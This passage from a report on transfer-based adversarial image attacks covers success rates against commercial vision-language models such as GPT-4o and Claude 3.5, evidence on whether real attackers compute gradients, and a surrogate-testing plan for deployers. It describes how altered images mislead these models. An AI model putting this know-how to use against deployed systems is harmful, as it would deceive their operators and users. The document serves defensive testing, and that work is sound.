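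The paper rounds these figures and calls them descriptive, so differences of 2 points mean little. It attributes most of the transfer to the surrogates' image encoders, which are all related to CLIP, the standard encoder that turns a picture into numbers for the language model.

A separate test on four encoders supports this in part. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP and 52% on EVA-CLIP, but only 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, which the paper treats as the true non-CLIP encoders. The success rate can therefore fall by about half when the encoder is unfamiliar. Since companies seldom disclose their encoders, an attacker can't easily predict which case applies.

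In another study, the models had to describe altered pictures. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) used ALBEF, an open model trained to match pictures with text, as the surrogate. Its attack had a success rate of 67.7% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o, compared with 52.7% and 58.7% for a baseline attack.

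The paper uses CLIP to score how well each description fits the picture, and counts a success when the score falls below a reference level. It averages success over levels from 0.20 to 0.40, in steps of 0.005, so these rates don't mean that two thirds of the descriptions were wrong. For example, if the description of an unaltered picture scores 0.30, it falls below 20 of the 41 levels and would count as a success rate of 49% with no attack. The improvement over the baseline is therefore more informative than either rate, and an operator would also want the rate for unaltered pictures.

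A stronger algorithm can make up for a smaller epsilon with these models too. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) attacked the search for captions that match a photograph, again with ALBEF as the surrogate and with an open CLIP model as the target. On one measure, an attack called DRA succeeded 44.8% of the time at 8/255 and 57.1% at 16/255. SimVLA reached 63.3% at 8/255, more than DRA achieved with twice the perturbation, and 72.2% at 16/255.

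Studies of commercial models go out of date quickly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are both several generations old. Other tests from 2026 include somewhat newer models. *On Success and Simplicity* covers GPT-4.1-Nano, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5-Mini, and *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which uses a CLIP surrogate, covers GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. A company may also change how it resizes pictures or filters requests without changing a model's name, so a success rate is hard to reproduce unless the study records the exact version and date.

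*Grounding-Driven Attack* uses a simpler measure for part of its evaluation, in which the model must assign each picture to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and answer with only the class name. This makes errors easy to count and compare across models, but it prevents the model from describing the picture or saying that it is unsure, as it could in ordinary use.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

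All of these attackers were researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that actual attackers use simple tactics rather than computed perturbations, and that security practitioners have therefore given defences against such perturbations low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

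NIST describes a commercial phishing detector that gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. Most of these samples differed from anything in its training data, and a small subset of the rest showed evasion techniques that attackers had known for decades.

Their explanation is that real attackers take the route that requires the fewest resources, and that the usual measure in research, the number of queries, leaves out human work. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise.

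More recent evidence also points to simple methods. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of well-known brands. Their performance on 451,514 real phishing pages, collected between July 2021 and July 2023, was 20.7% lower than on the curated datasets of earlier studies.

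The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages exploited the way the detector works, for example by leaving out the login form it looks for. Others had logos or layouts that the detector confused with legitimate ones, and many used simple changes such as a different colour or no logo at all. *Visual obfuscation*, from Push Security's catalogue of phishing techniques, likewise describes kits that redraw logos and swap backgrounds. Push Security sells protection against such attacks, but its account fits the independent study.

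This is good evidence that simple changes are common and often sufficient. It is weaker evidence that nobody computes gradients, for three reasons:

- The phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues covered samples that the detector was uncertain about. A well-made attack leaves the detector confidently wrong, so it would not have been among them.
- People examined the failures by eye. A faint perturbation on a logo could look exactly like an unaltered logo.
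- An incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported. A company that sees a single misclassified picture will probably take it for an ordinary error.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the gap themselves. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

A detector's failure also doesn't show that the attacker meant to evade it. Someone may have carelessly used an outdated logo that the detector happened to miss. Studies of failures can therefore overstate how many attackers are trying to evade a model, and can also miss the most careful ones.

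Two newer papers, neither about images, repeat the disagreement. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, cites the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best, but it assumes this similarity without testing it. However, the noise experiment by Mao and colleagues shows that random changes were enough against some image services at a large epsilon.

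For a deployer, the argument affects the order of the tests more than their content. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) already found that attackers have other methods besides adversarial examples. A deployer can sensibly test the methods attackers are known to use first, such as cropping, blurring and removing or recolouring a logo, and then test computed perturbations. Blocking only the simple methods makes computed perturbations relatively more attractive to attackers.

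### Testing with similar and dissimilar surrogates

A deployer who tests for transfer attacks can't try every surrogate an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel propose choosing a few by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks respond to the same images.

In its simplest form, the calculation starts with a table of activations for each network, with one row per image and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average, call the two tables *X* and *Y*. Then

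$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose each network has one unit, and its activations on three images, after centring, are (−1, 0, 1) for the deployed model and (−1, 1, 0) for a surrogate. The CKA is 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25. A surrogate with activations (−2, 0, 2) would have a CKA of 1, because the scale doesn't matter.

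Cox and Bunzel recommend at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one whose similarity score is above an upper threshold and one whose score is below a lower threshold. They suggest about 0.55 and 0.35 as starting points. In earlier work they cite, most convolutional networks have similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.57 with each other, with a median of about 0.45. The thresholds are therefore near the two ends of the usual range, and a deployer may have to train a surrogate specially to get one that counts as similar. Most public networks would fall between the thresholds and be excluded from the test.

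The reasoning is that similar surrogates should share more of the target's weaknesses, while dissimilar ones may reveal others. But CKA compares the models' responses to ordinary images, whereas transfer depends on their gradients, and two models with a CKA of 1 can have different gradients. For example, the four-pixel target has weights (3, −2, 1, 2), and a surrogate might have weights (3, −2, −1, 2). If the third pixel has the same value in every test picture, the two models' centred outputs are identical and their CKA is 1. A sign step computed on the surrogate still moves the third pixel the wrong way, so it reduces the target's margin by 6 units per unit of epsilon instead of 8.

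CKA is also symmetric, so it can't capture the common case where attacks transfer better from one model to another than in the other direction. It doesn't directly show whether a surrogate has a defence, which can matter more than the surrogate's architecture at a perturbation size of 4/255.

### What a sample of surrogates can establish

One successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a few failed attacks are only weak evidence that it has none. If a deployer could draw five surrogates at random from all those that attackers use, and none produced a successful attack, up to 45% of all such surrogates could still succeed, at 95% confidence. It would take 59 failures in a row to bring this upper limit below 5%. Surrogates chosen for high or low CKA aren't a random sample, so even these limits don't apply to them.

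Cox and Bunzel propose estimating the remaining risk by regression. With five surrogates, the regression would have only five points, so one unusual network could change its slope. The regression would also need to account for the algorithm and epsilon, which can reverse the order of two surrogates. Cox and Bunzel regard full coverage as infeasible, and their method is better suited to finding weaknesses than to certifying that a system has none.

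Unlike a transfer attacker, the deployer has access to the model and can run a white-box attack at the same epsilon to estimate roughly how much error a transfer attack could cause. If the white-box attack causes 20% error and a transfer attack from the best surrogate tested causes 8%, a better surrogate could plausibly close part of the gap. A transfer attack could even cause more error than the white-box attack if the defence relies on gradient masking.

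A practical test could cover four sets of surrogates: a network similar to the deployed one, a dissimilar one, an adversarially trained one and a small ensemble of different architectures. Testing each set with four algorithms from different families at epsilons of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would give 48 settings. The deployer should add a control with random noise of the same size at each epsilon, and a query-based attack if outsiders can query the system.

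Each altered image should go through the whole system, including resizing, compression, thresholds and any later models. The deployer can then compare the final decisions with those on unaltered images, and weight the errors by how much harm they cause and how likely a reviewer is to miss them.

The highest of the 48 success rates will be partly due to luck. If every setting had a true success rate of 10%, a test on 200 images per setting could easily produce a highest rate of about 15%. The deployer should therefore retest the few settings with the highest rates on new images before relying on the numbers.
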